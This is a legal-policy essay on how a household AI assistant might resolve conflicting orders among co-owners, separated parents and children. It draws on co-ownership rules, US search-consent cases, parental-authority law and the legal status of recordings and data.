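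A veto is clearly better for the memory. If the assistant wrongly keeps it, Ana and Ben can correct the mistake tomorrow, but they can't correct a wrongful deletion. California and German law support this by analogy, since both make it easier to act alone on matters that the other owner can put right later. California lets either spouse manage the furniture but requires both to agree to its sale. Under the German Civil Code, according to LawEuro, even an owner with 99% of the shares can't force a substantial change to the shared property.

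The veto should cover only shared records, such as the shopping lists. If it covered everything, Ben could keep information about Ana that she wants deleted, and she could fairly object. Co-owning a speaker doesn't make everything people have told it common property, so notes about only Ana or only Ben need a rule about information rather than ownership.

The company could also make wiping reversible by having the assistant lock the old memory away for 30 days before erasing it. Ana could stop using the memory immediately, and Ben would have a month to object. This is similar to Papinian's rule for an absent co-owner, with the advantage that nothing is destroyed before Ben can object.

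### Orders that leave no neutral way to do nothing

A veto works well only if the assistant can safely do nothing. Doing nothing is in one sense never neutral, since a dispute normally arises because one person wants a change and the other doesn't. So a more useful test is whether each person could still get what they wanted if the assistant ignored them both until tomorrow.

Most purchases pass. If Ana wants a sofa and Ben doesn't, she can still buy it next week. The memory passes too. Other orders don't:

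- The heating is always at some temperature, even when it is off. Turning it off in January because the owners can't agree gives both of them a house that neither wants.
- Ana's friend is at the front door, and Ben tells the assistant not to let her in. Leaving the door locked gives Ben exactly what he asked for.
- The subscription renews at midnight. Ben tells the assistant to cancel it and Ana tells it not to. If it does nothing, the company charges Ben's card.
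- The assistant deletes conversations after three months unless someone saves them. Here, inaction erases the record.
- Water is coming through the kitchen ceiling. One owner wants to shut off the supply and the other is in the shower.

The German rule on preservation applies to the water. If Ana and Ben own the home together, the assistant should obey whichever of them tells it to shut the valve, even if that interrupts someone's shower.

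The assistant can usually choose the outcome that is easier to reverse for both the subscription and the conversations. It can keep the conversations for another week while they argue. It can renew the service for one month, if the company offers that, and ask Ana to cover the charge, since Ben shouldn't have to pay for her side of the dispute.

Choosing the more reversible action doesn't resolve every dispute. Suppose Ana tells the assistant to record a family discussion and Ben tells it to stop. Stopping loses words that nobody can recover, while continuing records Ben against his will. Deleting the recording afterwards would limit the harm, but Ben would already have spoken differently because he knew the microphone was on. Resolving this dispute requires a reason to prefer one side, which counting owners doesn't provide.

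Disputes over removing a user have a better default. If Ana orders the assistant to remove Ben and he objects, the assistant can do nothing, and both keep their access. Neither can then remove the other by opening the app first, as either could if both were Admins in Google Home.

A German case shows what the remedy might be if Ana has already done it. In *Wiedereinräumung von Mitbesitz durch einstweilige Verfügung* (2024), the regional court in Würzburg (LG Würzburg) considered a couple who had rented a house together. After they separated, the woman changed the locks, and the man lost access to the house and to their dog. The court held that this was unlawful interference with his possession. He was originally entitled to have shared possession of the dog restored, but never to sole possession. By the time the court ruled, the two had agreed to stay apart, which made sharing impossible,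 so his application for the dog failed.

By analogy, the assistant should restore Ben as an equal user without removing Ana to punish her. It should do this quickly, while shared access still matters.

### When the police are at the door

The US Supreme Court has had to decide which resident can let the police into a shared home, a question close to Ana and Ben's. The Fourth Amendment prohibits unreasonable searches, and officers generally need a warrant to search a home unless somebody with authority over it consents.

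In *United States v. Matlock* (1974), officers arrested Matlock, a bank-robbery suspect, in the front yard of a Wisconsin house. They asked Gayle Graff, who came to the door, for permission to search the house, but didn't ask him. Graff told them that she and Matlock shared a bedroom and let them search, and they found $4,995 in the closet. The US Supreme Court held that the consent of one person with common authority over a place is valid against an absent person who shares that authority.

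According to a footnote, common authority rests on people's mutual use of the place and their "joint access or control for most purposes", not on property law. Each of them can permit a search in their own right, and the others have accepted the risk that one of them will. The footnote gives the example of a landlord, who owns the house but can't consent to a search of the tenant's home.

This complicates using ownership to settle who commands an assistant, because a person can own a place and lack this kind of authority, or have the authority without owning anything. In Ana's kitchen, Ben would share common authority over the speaker even if Ana alone had bought it. The court was interpreting the Constitution, so it didn't reject property law as a guide to other household disputes. But to determine which resident could make a decision affecting the others, it looked at how people shared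 the home.

*Matlock* did not decide whether one resident's consent is enough when another is present and refuses. In Georgia in 2001, Janet Randolph told officers that her estranged husband, Scott, used cocaine and that there was evidence in the house. Scott refused to let them search it, so they asked Janet, who agreed and led them to a bedroom, where an officer found a drinking straw with white residue. The court held, five to three, that the search was invalid as to Scott because the objection of a resident who is present overrides another resident's consent.

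Justice Souter's majority opinion relies on what people normally expect of each other. No sensible visitor would accept one resident's invitation to come in while another stood at the door saying "stay out". Souter wrote that people who live together have to resolve disagreements about their shared rooms by "voluntary accommodation, not by appeals to authority". Neither resident has a general right to overrule the other, even about the color of the curtains.

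The opinion also separates kinds of permission. It quotes a treatise's suggestion that a child of eight might be able to let a caller into the part of the house where a salesman would normally go. But nobody would expect the child to be able to authorize a search of the parents' bedroom. Mia is eight, and the same distinction supports letting her ask the speaker for a story but not open Ben's messages.

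Chief Justice Roberts, dissenting, pointed out that if neither resident has the authority to overrule the other, the one who objects has no more authority than the one who consents. He wrote that telling them to accommodate each other leaves them like two gentlemen who each insist that the other enter the room first. He also thought that some visitors might come in despite an objection, such as a guest who had traveled a long way or one whom two of three residents had invited.

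Roberts is right that equality between two people doesn't give the one who says no a veto unless there is some further reason to favor that person. The majority had such a reason, because the Fourth Amendment gives special protection to the privacy of the home against the government. The police could also have taken Janet's information to a magistrate and asked for a warrant instead. Neither point applies to Ana and Ben's thermostat. Ben's preference for 23 degrees has no constitutional priority over Ana's for 18, and neither of them can take the dispute to a magistrate.

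The veto also lasts only while the person objecting is present. In *Fernandez v. California* (2014), officers came to a Los Angeles apartment after hearing screams and found Roxanne Rojas bleeding. Walter Fernandez appeared and told them that they had no right to come in. They suspected that he had assaulted her, so they removed him and arrested him. About an hour later an officer returned, and Rojas consented to a search. The US Supreme Court upheld the search by six votes to three, holding that someone absent because of a lawful arrest is in the same position as someone absent for any other reason.

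Justice Alito, writing for the majority, asked how any other rule would work. An objection might last a week, a year, or all of a 15-year prison sentence. A resident might try to object in advance by putting a sign in front of the house. Courts would have to decide which officers an objection bound, and whether that included officers who had never heard of it.

Justice Ginsburg answered in dissent that the officers could hardly have forgotten his refusal within the hour. She also thought social habits were a poor guide to police searches, because police have powers private visitors lack, such as handcuffing the person who objects and taking him away.

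Justice Scalia's concurrence in *Fernandez* is the most useful one for a property theory. He considered whether a guest trespasses if one co-owner invites the guest in and the other forbids it. There was little authority on the question. One treatise supported the objector, but most of the sources Scalia cited suggested that the guest does not trespass. If that is correct, property law leans toward letting either resident invite a visitor, while *Randolph* lets a resident who is present keep the police out.

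Whether a resident is home matters much less for an assistant than for the police. The majority in *Randolph* didn't want officers to have to look for a resident who might object, and the majority in *Fernandez* didn't want them to have to keep track of old objections. An assistant can message Ben at work and wait a few minutes for a reply. It can also store his objection with the date and the exact order it concerns. So it has no good reason to treat his absence as consent. Papinian's rule, which lets an absent co-owner have harmful changes undone, fits better.

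This still leaves Alito's question about duration. If Ben told the speaker once last winter that he objected to anything above the baseline, that shouldn't bind Ana forever. Objections could expire after a month unless the person renews them, with a reminder shortly before. The month is arbitrary, and a family could choose another period.

The police cases most resemble a household's own disputes when an order would expose the home to an outsider. Suppose an insurer investigating the kitchen flood asks for the camera footage, and Ana agrees but Ben refuses. The insurer isn't the government, so the Fourth Amendment doesn't apply, but Souter's visitor is still a sensible comparison. Someone who wants to look around a shared home should hesitate when one resident says no. The assistant can preserve the footage and withhold it until the couple agree or a court orders otherwise.

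That comparison works because Ana and Ben are equals. Souter made an exception for households with a recognized hierarchy, such as parent and child, so *Randolph* gives Dev no veto over his parents' orders.

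## Who commands an assistant that belongs to a child?

Ana and Ben can overrule Dev about the heating because they are his parents, and it makes no difference who bought the thermostat. An assistant that Dev owns is a harder case. He is 15 and can have title to things, so if the owner's order always won, he could tell his parents to leave his speaker alone. (Suppose here that Ben is the father of both children.)

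### Title for the child, control for an adult

At first sight, California law favors Dev. Section 7502 of the state's Family Code, which LegalFina reproduces, reads: "The parent, as such, has no control over the property of the child." The rule is still current, and Public.Law's *Family Code section 7502* lists its last update as 1994.

But section 7502 covers only a child's property, and a parent who tells a boy to put his phone away is directing the boy. According to FindLaw, parents may be able to temporarily take a child's belongings, look after them and return them at a set time, though how long depends on local law. The child still owns them. So Ana could probably put Dev's speaker in a drawer for a week, but if she sold it or gave it to Mia, she would be treating it as her own.

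The words "as such" also leave room for a parent to control a child's property in another role, such as "custodian" under the Uniform Transfers to Minors Act, a model law that American states enact in their own versions. An adult gives property to a child and names a custodian to manage it. (This custodian has much more power than someone who merely has custody in the sense used here.) Under California's version, in FindLaw's *California Code, Probate Code*, the gift is irrevocable and the property is "indefeasibly vested in the minor", so nobody can take the title back. The custodian has all powers over the property except those the Act gives the child.

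Suppose Ruth gives Mia a home robot in this way. Stimmel Law explains that the giver of a tangible thing with no title document can't also be the custodian, because the handover helps to prove that the gift took place. Ruth therefore names Ana as custodian. In Minnesota, according to Justia's *2023 Minnesota Statutes, Section 527.33* (2023), a custodian has all the powers over the property that unmarried adults have over their own, but may use them only as custodian. Ana could therefore choose the robot's settings and decide who else may use it. She couldn't send it to clean her office every evening, because she holds those powers on Mia's behalf.

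The Act also makes the custodian accountable. In California, Public.Law's *Probate Code section 3912* requires her to keep the child's property separate from everyone else's and to record every transaction. The Minnesota Revisor of Statutes' *2007 Minnesota Statutes* (2007) let children inspect such records from the age of 14. An assistant could easily copy this rule by showing older children a log of the orders their parents gave it.

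In Germany, parents get similar powers over a child's property without a formal gift, which few families would draw up for a household device. Betanet's *Sorgerecht* (2026) divides parental care into care for the child's person, care for the child's assets, and legal representation. According to the *Germany Parental Responsibility National Report*, whoever holds parental responsibility has possession of the child's property. If the family lived in Munich, Dev would own his speaker, but his parents would possess and manage it. They would have to act in his best interests and take account of his growing ability to act responsibly on his own, according to a guide by the law firm Witzel Erb Backu & Partner for the legal publisher Chambers.

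Under the 2021 text in LawEuro's *Title 3. Curatorship*, a German donor could have a curator manage a gift to a child instead of the parents. A grandmother who distrusted Ana and Ben could give Dev an assistant on those terms. Ana and Ben could still send Dev to bed, because care for his person is separate from care for his assets.

### The father who took the phone

Prosecutors in Texas once treated a confiscated phone as stolen property. In September 2013, Ronald Jackson took away his 12-year-old daughter's iPhone to punish her for a text insulting his girlfriend. The girl's mother, Michelle Steppe, called the police. Officers came within hours and asked Jackson for the phone, but he refused.

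According to First Coast News' *Dallas dad not guilty for taking tween daughter's phone*, Jackson received a citation for petty theft three months later, and the city offered him a plea deal if he returned the phone. He asked for a jury trial. The city then had the case refiled as a more serious charge, carrying up to six months in jail, and police arrested him at home in the middle of the night in April 2015.

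According to the reports, Steppe's side of the family paid for the phone, but accounts of the phone plan differ. Steppe told First Coast News that she had bought the phone and kept the plan in her name. IOL's *Dad not guilty of stealing girl's phone*, a Washington Post story, reports that Steppe and her fiancé bought the phone but that it was on Jackson's plan. The phone might also have become the girl's property if her mother gave it to her. None of the reports mentions a ruling on who owned it. The parents had never married. They shared custody, and Jackson took the phone during his visitation time.

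In 2016, Judge Lisa Green ended the two-day trial by ordering the jury to find Jackson not guilty, because the state had not presented sufficient evidence. So the jury never decided whether a father's authority over his daughter overrides her mother's claim to a phone the mother bought. Coble's *TX Dad, Charged With Theft for Taking Daughter's Phone, Acquitted* wrongly treats the verdict as the jury's own choice, but suggests a legal argument that could have supported an acquittal. Under the Texas penal code, an owner's "effective consent" includes consent from someone legally authorized to act for the owner. If the daughter owned the phone, Jackson could plausibly have consented on her behalf to taking it himself. If Steppe owned it, it is hard to see how he could have acted for her.

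Steppe's complaint was narrower than the charge. She told the Post that she supported Jackson taking the phone as a punishment, but not his failure to return it to her after the visit. He still had it after the trial. Her distinction is sensible, because Jackson was entitled to impose discipline during the visit, but not to keep someone else's phone for good.

A similar case in Michigan depended on who owned the phone. Jodie May took her 15-year-old daughter's iPhone after trouble at school, and her ex-husband told the police that the phone was his. WSVN's *Mother charged with theft for taking daughter's cellphone away as punishment* reports that prosecutors dropped the larceny charge just before trial because they had learned that the daughter owned the phone. The daughter's ownership helped May, who had authority over her daughter but not over her ex-husband's belongings.

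A Spanish judge reached a similar result without discussing ownership. *Sentencia núm. 141* (2017), from the criminal court Juzgado de lo Penal número 1 de Almería, concerned a mother who took a phone from her 15-year-old son, after a slight struggle, when he wouldn't stop playing on it to study. The prosecutor asked for nine months in prison for ill-treatment. The judge acquitted her, holding that she had properly exercised her parental authority, and added that she would have been at fault if she had let him go on playing.

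The two American cases ended in a directed acquittal and a dropped charge, which set no precedent, so they show only how officials handled two disputes. The Spanish judgment does give reasons, all of them about the boy's education.

### What children can do with current products

In Google Home, only a parent in a Family Link group, which Google provides for supervising children's accounts, can invite a child under 13 or the local age of digital consent. Mia would join as a Member without the Activity and Settings permissions, but she could still control lights, play music and unlock doors, according to Android Authority's *Google Home's new sharing tools are now available to everyone* (2025). Google also counts live camera views among the basic controls that every Member has.

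An eight-year-old who can't change the heating schedule may still be able to open the front door. Unlocking the door when a stranger is outside means dealing with an outsider, even though it also looks like everyday use. Parents would probably want a separate switch for locks. Google does bar child accounts from changing parental controls, content filters and YouTube settings, and it warns that some Family Link tools don't work in the home.

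An Amazon Family can include up to four children and four teenagers. Parents manage the children's profiles and can choose what each child sees and set time limits. A teenager who joins now also gets a profile rather than an account, because Amazon still recognizes teen accounts only if they date from before April 7, 2025. Dev would therefore presumably have to register a new speaker under a parent's account. Amazon lets only the "device owner" deregister or reset a device. If that means the person whose account the device is registered under, Ana would be the "owner" of a speaker that Dev had bought.

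ChatGPT divides control between parent and teenager in more detail. OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT* explains that a parent and a teenager can link their accounts, and either can send the invitation. The parent can then set quiet hours, when the teenager can't use ChatGPT, and turn off features such as voice, image generation and saved memories. The teenager can see these settings but can't change them.

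Linking doesn't let the parent read conversations or watch activity as it happens. The parent may get a notice when trained reviewers find a serious concern about self-harm or disordered eating. In July 2026, OpenAI extended these notices to cover teenagers whose accounts it bans for violent activity. A notice briefly describes the concern and never includes the conversation.

Either the parent or the teenager can unlink the accounts at any time. If the teenager does, the parent gets a message and loses control of the settings. This makes the parent's authority over the software weaker than it looks, though Ana can still take the phone away. The controls end when ChatGPT identifies the account holder as 18 or older.

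### Three orders to Dev's speaker

Suppose Dev spends $150 of his bakery wages on a speaker that runs a chatbot and connects to his phone. In California, even his ownership of the speaker would depend partly on his parents. Section 7500 of the Family Code, reproduced by FindLaw, entitles both parents equally to a minor child's earnings unless the child is emancipated (legally independent). Justia's *2011 California Code, Family Code, Section 7504* (2011) allows a parent to give up that right. *Parents' Right to Retain Earnings* (1978) criticized the state's courts for still distinguishing a child's "wages" from a child's "property", because the distinction made it harder for children to become economically independent.

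Under that distinction, Ana and Ben could have claimed the $150. If they let Dev keep it and he spent it on the speaker, the speaker is probably his property, and being his parents does not by itself give them control over it. German law seems more favorable to children who earn money. Section 1602 of the Civil Code, in the Federal Ministry of Justice's English translation, requires parents to pay maintenance only to the extent that a minor's income from work and assets is not enough, which implies that a minor can have income from work.

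This example assumes that Dev owns the speaker. Ana tells it to switch off at ten every night, to report where Dev is, and to read out what he said to it yesterday. The table gives this reference's own answers, changing one fact at a time. In the last column, Mia, who is eight, has bought a speaker with birthday money.

| Ana's order | Dev bought it | Ana bought it for Dev | Mia bought it |
|---|---|---|---|
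| Switch off at ten | Obey | Obey | Obey |
| Report the child's location | Obey only for a specific worry, and tell Dev | The same | Obey |
| Read out conversations | Refuse, but warn Ana of serious danger | The same | Usually obey, and let Mia know |

Changing the buyer doesn't affect any of Ana's three orders, while changing the child's age affects two of them.

The order to switch the speaker off is about Dev's sleep. The Spanish judge regarded studying as part of the upbringing a mother has to see to, and bedtime is the same kind of decision. The speaker should still respond if Dev calls for help at three in the morning. If he were 17 and worked late shifts, he would have a better case for keeping it on, but that case would rest on his age and job, and the receipt still wouldn't matter.

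Location is harder, because parents have a duty to supervise their children and can't do it without some idea of where they are. German law includes supervision in parental care, but it also requires parents to respect a child's growing independence. If Dev is two hours late and isn't answering his phone, the assistant should tell Ana where he is. If she wants to track him around town every afternoon, it should refuse, and owning his phone wouldn't give her a better reason. Mia still can't get home safely on her own from some places, so supervising her includes knowing where she is most of the time.

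Ana might say the third order is necessary for the same reason as the second. A short warning may tell her too little to act on, and OpenAI acknowledges that its notices may miss some concerns. FindLaw also warns that parents can be liable for a child's cyberbullying, so she has a practical reason to want the details. These are serious points, but they support warning her when there are signs of danger more than letting her read everything. Dev may ask the assistant about his health or a girl at school because he doesn't want to ask his mother. If he expects her to hear the answers, he will probably stop asking, and she will learn no more than before.

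OpenAI's rule for teenagers suits Dev, but it would be too strict for Mia. She can't judge whether a chatbot is giving her bad advice, and a parent who checks its advice is doing much the same as one who looks at her picture books. The change from one rule to the other should be gradual, and no age is obviously the right one for it. A company that builds an assistant will have to choose an age anyway, because it can learn a child's date of birth far more easily than it can judge the child's maturity.

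Dev's ownership of the speaker still matters in some cases. If Mia wants it to tell her a story, he can refuse because it is his, and at eight she will understand the reason even if she dislikes it. His ownership also limits how his parents can punish him. Ana may keep the speaker in a drawer until Sunday, but she should then return it with his settings intact.

### When the parents live apart

Suppose Ana and Ben separate, and Dev spends alternate weeks with each of them. Ana wants his speaker off at ten, while Ben tells it to stay on until midnight. Parental authority settled the bedtime dispute when they agreed, but both parents have that authority, so it doesn't determine which of them the speaker should obey now that they disagree.

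In WRAL's *Another parent arrested for taking away her child's smartphone*, King, a family lawyer, says that whichever parent the child is staying with generally decides about technology and discipline, unless a court order guarantees the child use of the phone. Separated parents in the disputes King describes often argue instead that whoever bought the phone should decide how the child uses it.

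This rule works well for the bedtime dispute. The speaker follows Ana's limit in her weeks and Ben's in his, and needs only the parents' calendar. The rule is also easier to defend than most ways of taking turns, since the parent who lets Dev stay up late also has to wake him for school. A punishment should normally end at the handover too, as Steppe thought. If Ben blocks the speaker on Saturday because Dev was rude, the block ends when Dev goes back to Ana, unless she keeps it.

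Under German law, separated parents who share parental custody must agree on important matters, but the parent with whom the child usually lives can decide everyday ones alone, according to a research paper for the Bundestag, the German parliament. IHK's *Hinweise zur elterlichen Sorge* (2023) describes everyday matters as those that come up often and have no effects that are hard to reverse. By that description, the speaker's bedtime is an everyday matter, but letting a chatbot act as Dev's therapist might not be.

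If parents can't agree on something important, a German family court can give one of them the power to decide that matter only. stark-familie.info's *Übertragung der Entscheidungsbefugnis nach § 1628 BGB* describes a dispute over a child's primary school, in which the higher regional court in Frankfurt held in 2019 that one parent should get only the choice of school, not authority over schooling in general. An assistant could divide authority the same way. If a court let Ana decide whether Dev may use a chatbot for therapy, the assistant should follow her on that question and still obey Ben about bedtime during his weeks.

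ChatGPT's controls don't allow for this, because each teenager can link to only one parent at a time. If Dev links to Ana, her quiet hours apply at Ben's house too, and Ben can't change them. Dev can also unlink from her and invite Ben, who lets him use ChatGPT until midnight. Ana would get a message, but she couldn't stop the change. This gives Dev the deciding vote between his parents, much as a 2% share in the family's speaker would have. OpenAI could let both parents link and each set a schedule for their own weeks.

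California property law gives an answer to the bedtime dispute that has nothing to do with how much sleep Dev needs. If Ana and Ben were married, section 771 of the Family Code would make the earnings of a child living with Ana after the separation her separate property, as Public.Law's *Family Code section 771* shows. Ana might then argue that a speaker Dev bought with those earnings was hers, not Ben's and perhaps not even Dev's.

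The rule that the parent with the child decides must also stop each parent from intruding on the other's home. King has seen parents use children's phones to track the children's location during the other parent's time, and ask the children to film or record while there. ABA Journal's *Judge Points Finger at 10-Year-Old's iPhone* reports that New York Justice Jeffrey Sunshine compared a boy's iPhone to a spy tool. The boy lived with his father and photographed him with it, which the judge considered too great an intrusion into the father's life. The judge wanted the iPhone replaced with an ordinary cell phone.

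An assistant with a microphone could collect far more than that boy did, without Dev doing anything. So when Dev is at Ben's, the speaker shouldn't send Ana recordings or reports of what goes on there, even if she asks about her own son. It also shouldn't read her Dev's messages to Ben. King notes that judges usually want children to be able to speak privately with a parent. If Dev is in danger, the assistant can warn Ana without sharing unrelated details about Ben's home life.

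Some orders have effects that last longer than a parent's week. On his last evening with Dev, Ben might tell the speaker to erase two years of saved schoolwork because he thinks the boy relies on it too much. Ana couldn't restore it on Monday. The speaker should keep the work until both parents agree to erase it, and should also ask Dev, since he wrote it.

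## Can property rules settle who may see or delete what the assistant knows?

Dev wrote his own schoolwork, so it is fairly clear that the speaker should ask him before erasing it. Most of the information a household assistant holds has a less clear-cut origin.

Suppose Ana and Ben are still together. One evening in the kitchen, Ana asks the assistant to find a doctor for Dev, who has been having panic attacks. Ben answers before the assistant does, they start arguing, and the assistant saves a 50-second recording. In it, Ana describes the attacks, and Ben says that Dev is too young for pills, which only made Ben worse when he was depressed at college. By the next morning, Ana has told the assistant to send the recording to the doctor, Ben has told it to delete the recording, and Dev, who heard raised voices through the wall, has asked to listen to it.

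Ana can claim the recording as hers because she owns the device that made it. She and Ben can both claim it because they spoke the words, and Dev can claim it because they were talking about him. The table treats each of these reasons as a rule of ownership and assumes that if there are two owners, either may forbid an order.

| The recording belongs to | Send it to the doctor | Delete it | Play it to Dev |
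|---|---|---|---|
| The device's owner (Ana) | Yes | Only if Ana agrees | Only if Ana agrees |
| Whoever spoke (Ana and Ben) | No, because Ben objects | No, because Ana objects | Only if both agree |
| The person described (Dev, and Ben for one sentence) | Only if Dev agrees, without Ben's sentence | Ben's sentence only, unless Dev agrees to the rest | Yes, without Ben's sentence |

The owner rule is the easiest for an assistant to apply but the hardest to defend, because buying the speaker did not give Ana rights over the story of Ben's depression or over Dev's conversations. Giving the recording to whoever spoke fits the way people normally control what they tell others. But if Ben had been alone in the kitchen, describing Dev's attacks to his brother on the phone, that rule would let him send the recording to anyone he liked. The third rule, which gives control to the person being discussed,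 protects Dev. Taken literally, though, it would stop his parents from describing his symptoms to a doctor without his permission, and it would give Mia, who is eight, the same veto.

### Why information is hard to own

Most property rules exist to decide who gets a thing that only one person can use at a time. The people in this dispute can all have the recording, because copying data leaves the original where it was, but they disagree about who else should hear it.

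Disclosure is also permanent. Ruth can return a borrowed robot, but she can't unlearn what she has heard about Dev. Wiping the assistant's memory is just as permanent, so the reasons for giving each co-owner a veto over a wipe apply to disclosure too, but it is hard to decide who has the veto over disclosure.

A single record can concern several people in different ways. Ana's interest in the recording is medical, Ben's is in one embarrassing sentence about his depression, and Dev's is in all of it. Splitting the recording into parts helps only a little, because Ben's sentence is private to him but is also his reason for opposing medication for Dev, and a doctor might want to know about the family history.

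A person who owned an audio recording would own very little of what the assistant knew, because the assistant may also store the information in other forms. An assistant with a memory may keep a transcript and a note that Dev has panic attacks, and the note may lead it to suggest quieter music in the evening. If Ben gets the audio deleted, the assistant still has the note.

### From an exam paper to the 2025 Act

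English judges faced a simpler version of this problem in the 1970s. Macfarlanes' *Stop thief confidential information theft and the protection of trade secret* describes a civil engineering student who dishonestly obtained his upcoming exam paper, read it and put it back. He hadn't stolen the paper, since he never meant to keep it, so the prosecution argued that he had stolen the information in it. The Theft Act 1968 defines property to include "other intangible property", which seems broad enough to cover information.

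The High Court disagreed, holding in *Oxford v Moss* (decided in 1978 and reported in 1979) that information is not property for the purposes of theft. The university's right to confidentiality was a right over property rather than a right in it. NZPA-Reuter's *Exam. 'preview' not criminal* quotes one of the judges as saying that the student's conduct deserved condemnation by any standards and that a layman would call it cheating. Similarly, if Ruth listened to the recording while the family was away, she would have behaved badly, but under English law she wouldn't have stolen anything from Ana, Ben or Dev.

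In *Your Response v Datateam* (2014), a civil case, the court was no more willing to apply property rules to information than courts have been in theft cases, where they read criminal statutes cautiously. Datateam, a magazine publisher, had hired Your Response to manage its subscriber database. According to Slaw's *More Thoughts on Information as Property*, Your Response refused to return the database until it was paid, after a dispute over payment. A mechanic may keep a car on the same terms, but Olswang's *Tangible vs intangible* explains that this right, called a possessory lien, generally extends only to tangible property.

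The Court of Appeal refused to extend the lien to electronic information. According to Out-Law, a legal news service, the judges reasoned that a person can control such information but can't possess it. In an English household, then, Ben couldn't claim a lien entitling him to withhold the family's records until Ana paid half of the subscription. He might change the password and lock her out, but that control wouldn't give him a possessor's rights.

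Both decisions predate the UK Parliament's *Property (Digital Assets etc) Act 2025* (2025), which came into force in England, Wales and Northern Ireland on December 2, 2025. English law traditionally recognized two kinds of personal property: things in possession, which are physical objects such as Ana's speaker, and things in action, which are rights that the holder enforces by suing, such as debts. Under section 1 of the Act, a thing that is neither, such as a crypto-token, can still be property.

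The Act changes less than it seems to, because it removes one obstacle without declaring that anything is property. The Law Commission, the public body that recommended the Act, confirms in *The Property (Digital Assets etc) Act 2025 has received Royal Assent* that the courts must work out the limits of the new category and the rights that go with it. An earlier draft described digital things as "capable of being" property. According to the law firm Freshfields, the drafters dropped those words after complaints that they seemed to include everything.

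Out-Law's *Law Commission clarifies new digital asset property law intentions* explains that, in the Commission's own view, a thing should qualify only if it is rivalrous, meaning that one person's use of it interferes with someone else's, and exists independently of any legal claim to it. "Pure information" fails this test, and the Commission doesn't expect that ever to change. Most digital files, records and email accounts probably fail too. So what Ana and Ben said in the kitchen is almost certainly not property in England. The audio file probably isn't either, though a court could decide otherwise.

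*Digital Files under the Criminal Law* (2017) reports that New Zealand's Supreme Court, by contrast, held in *Dixon v R* that digital files are property under the country's Crimes Act. That ruling might help a family whose files an outsider had copied, but it doesn't settle which of the three orders the assistant should follow, because someone would still have to decide whether the file was Ana's, Ben's or Dev's.

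### Locked files on a shared computer

American courts have come closer to the household's problem, usually in cases where police wanted to search a computer that two people shared. The leading example is *Trulock v. Freeh* (2001), decided by the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court whose territory includes Virginia. Notra Trulock, a former intelligence director at the Department of Energy, lived in Linda Conrad's townhouse. They shared a computer, but each protected their files with a password the other didn't know. After FBI agents questioned Conrad for about three hours, she signed a form consenting to a search, and an agent looked at Trulock's protected files.

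The case reached the court before trial, so the judges had to assume that the couple's account was true. On that account, they held that Conrad's consent was involuntary, and that even voluntary consent wouldn't have covered Trulock's files. She could consent to a general search of the computer. But the judges compared his password to the lock on a footlocker in a shared bedroom, and since he had hidden it from her, he hadn't taken the risk that she would let others in. As in *Matlock*, authority to consent did not come from "a mere property interest". The agents were still immune from the claim about his files, because no earlier case had settled the point.

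In the Fourth Circuit case *United States v. Buckner* (2007), Michelle Buckner had leased the family computer in her name alone but used it only occasionally, to play solitaire. She told the police to take whatever they needed. Her husband Frank testified that only he knew the password to his files. The court held that Michelle had no actual authority over those files, but it upheld the search because the officers had seen no sign of a password and reasonably believed that she could consent.

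Michelle's lease didn't give her authority over Frank's files, so being the account holder shouldn't give Ana authority over whatever Ben keeps behind his own PIN. The officers' excuse that they didn't know about the password isn't available to an assistant that manages everyone's profiles and knows which ones are locked. The court also said it wasn't approving the use of technology to deliberately avoid discovering passwords.

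An assistant can also check for a lock without asking anyone how they feel. The Eighth Circuit, another federal appeals court, lists the facts courts usually consider: whether the person consenting actually used the computer, whether it was in a shared area and, often most importantly, whether the other person's files had a password. But a lock may not protect a file forever. In *United States v. Stanley*, a co-owner had sole possession of a computer for two years while Stanley was in prison. The court rejected his argument that passwords from before that period still prevented her from consenting to a search.

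These cases limit what the police may do, not what a partner may do, but their reasoning about risk applies well to partners too. Ben accepts that Ana may hear what he says in front of her, but setting a PIN shows that he hasn't accepted that she may read the rest. Dev's locked conversations are also subject to his parents' authority, within the limits already described for a 15-year-old. The reasoning is harder to apply to the kitchen recording, which nobody locked and which is in a shared log because the assistant happened to be listening.

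One person's consent can be enough to release a home assistant's recordings. *I Call Alexa to the Stand* (Burkett, 2018) describes a murder investigation in Arkansas in which Amazon refused to hand over the recordings from an Echo. In 2017 the accused man, who owned the device, agreed to release them, so the court never ruled on whether the police were entitled to them. His agreement was a reasonable way to end that dispute, but a general rule based on it would let a speaker's owner release the words of everyone who had talked near it.

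### The EU's Data Act: access for the owner

The European Union's Data Act, adopted in 2023 and applicable since September 2025, does start from ownership. It lets the "user" of a connected product obtain the data that its use generates and have the company pass the data on to someone else. It gives rights of access without making anyone the owner of the data. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amendments, mainly on trade secrets, cloud services and governments' access to company data.

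Under the 2023 text, a user is a person who owns the connected product, has a temporary contractual right to use it, or receives a related service. If the family lived in Munich, Ana would qualify as a user because she owns the speaker. Ben might qualify because he receives the service, although the contract is in Ana's name. Dev and Mia probably aren't users in the legal sense, even though they talk to the speaker every day.

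For co-owners, the Act's preamble sensibly provides that where several people count as users, the product should let each of them have the data that he or she generates. So if Ana and Ben had bought the speaker together, Ben could ask for the record of his own commands, but his half share wouldn't entitle him to the record of Ana's.

The Act covers virtual assistants only so far as they interact with a connected product or a related service. It therefore covers the record of who told the assistant to turn up the heating, but not Dev's conversation with a chatbot about panic attacks, as long as that conversation has nothing to do with operating a device. The preamble also excludes content that people record, which probably excludes the kitchen recording.

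Even where the Act does apply, the company may give Ana data about another person only if it has a legal basis under data protection law. A heating log that shows Ben turning up the radiator at one in the morning every Thursday is partly information about Ben. As the device's owner, Ana has a right to ask for the log, but whether she gets it depends partly on him.

### Data protection at home

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives rights to the person the data is about, called the data subject, regardless of who owns the device. Most of its duties fall on the "controller", whoever decides why and how to process the data. Ana, Ben and Dev all have rights over the recording, because it contains Ana's and Ben's voices and describes Dev. They can ask for a copy of their data and, in some circumstances, for its erasure. If Dev asks Amazon for a copy, that copy must not adversely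 affect the rights of others, such as Ben, but the regulation has no formula for weighing the father's embarrassment against the son's curiosity.

Ana might be a controller too, which would give the others rights against her. *Between a rock and a hard place* (De Conca, 2020) examines whether the owner of a smart speaker shares control of visitors' data with Amazon or Google. The EU's Court of Justice had made this plausible in 2018, when it held that people who ran a Facebook page were joint controllers with Facebook, although they couldn't negotiate its terms and didn't need access to the personal data. By the same reasoning, Ana might be a joint controller because she chose the speaker, decides which tasks it does, and sets off the collection of a guest's words by not pressing mute.

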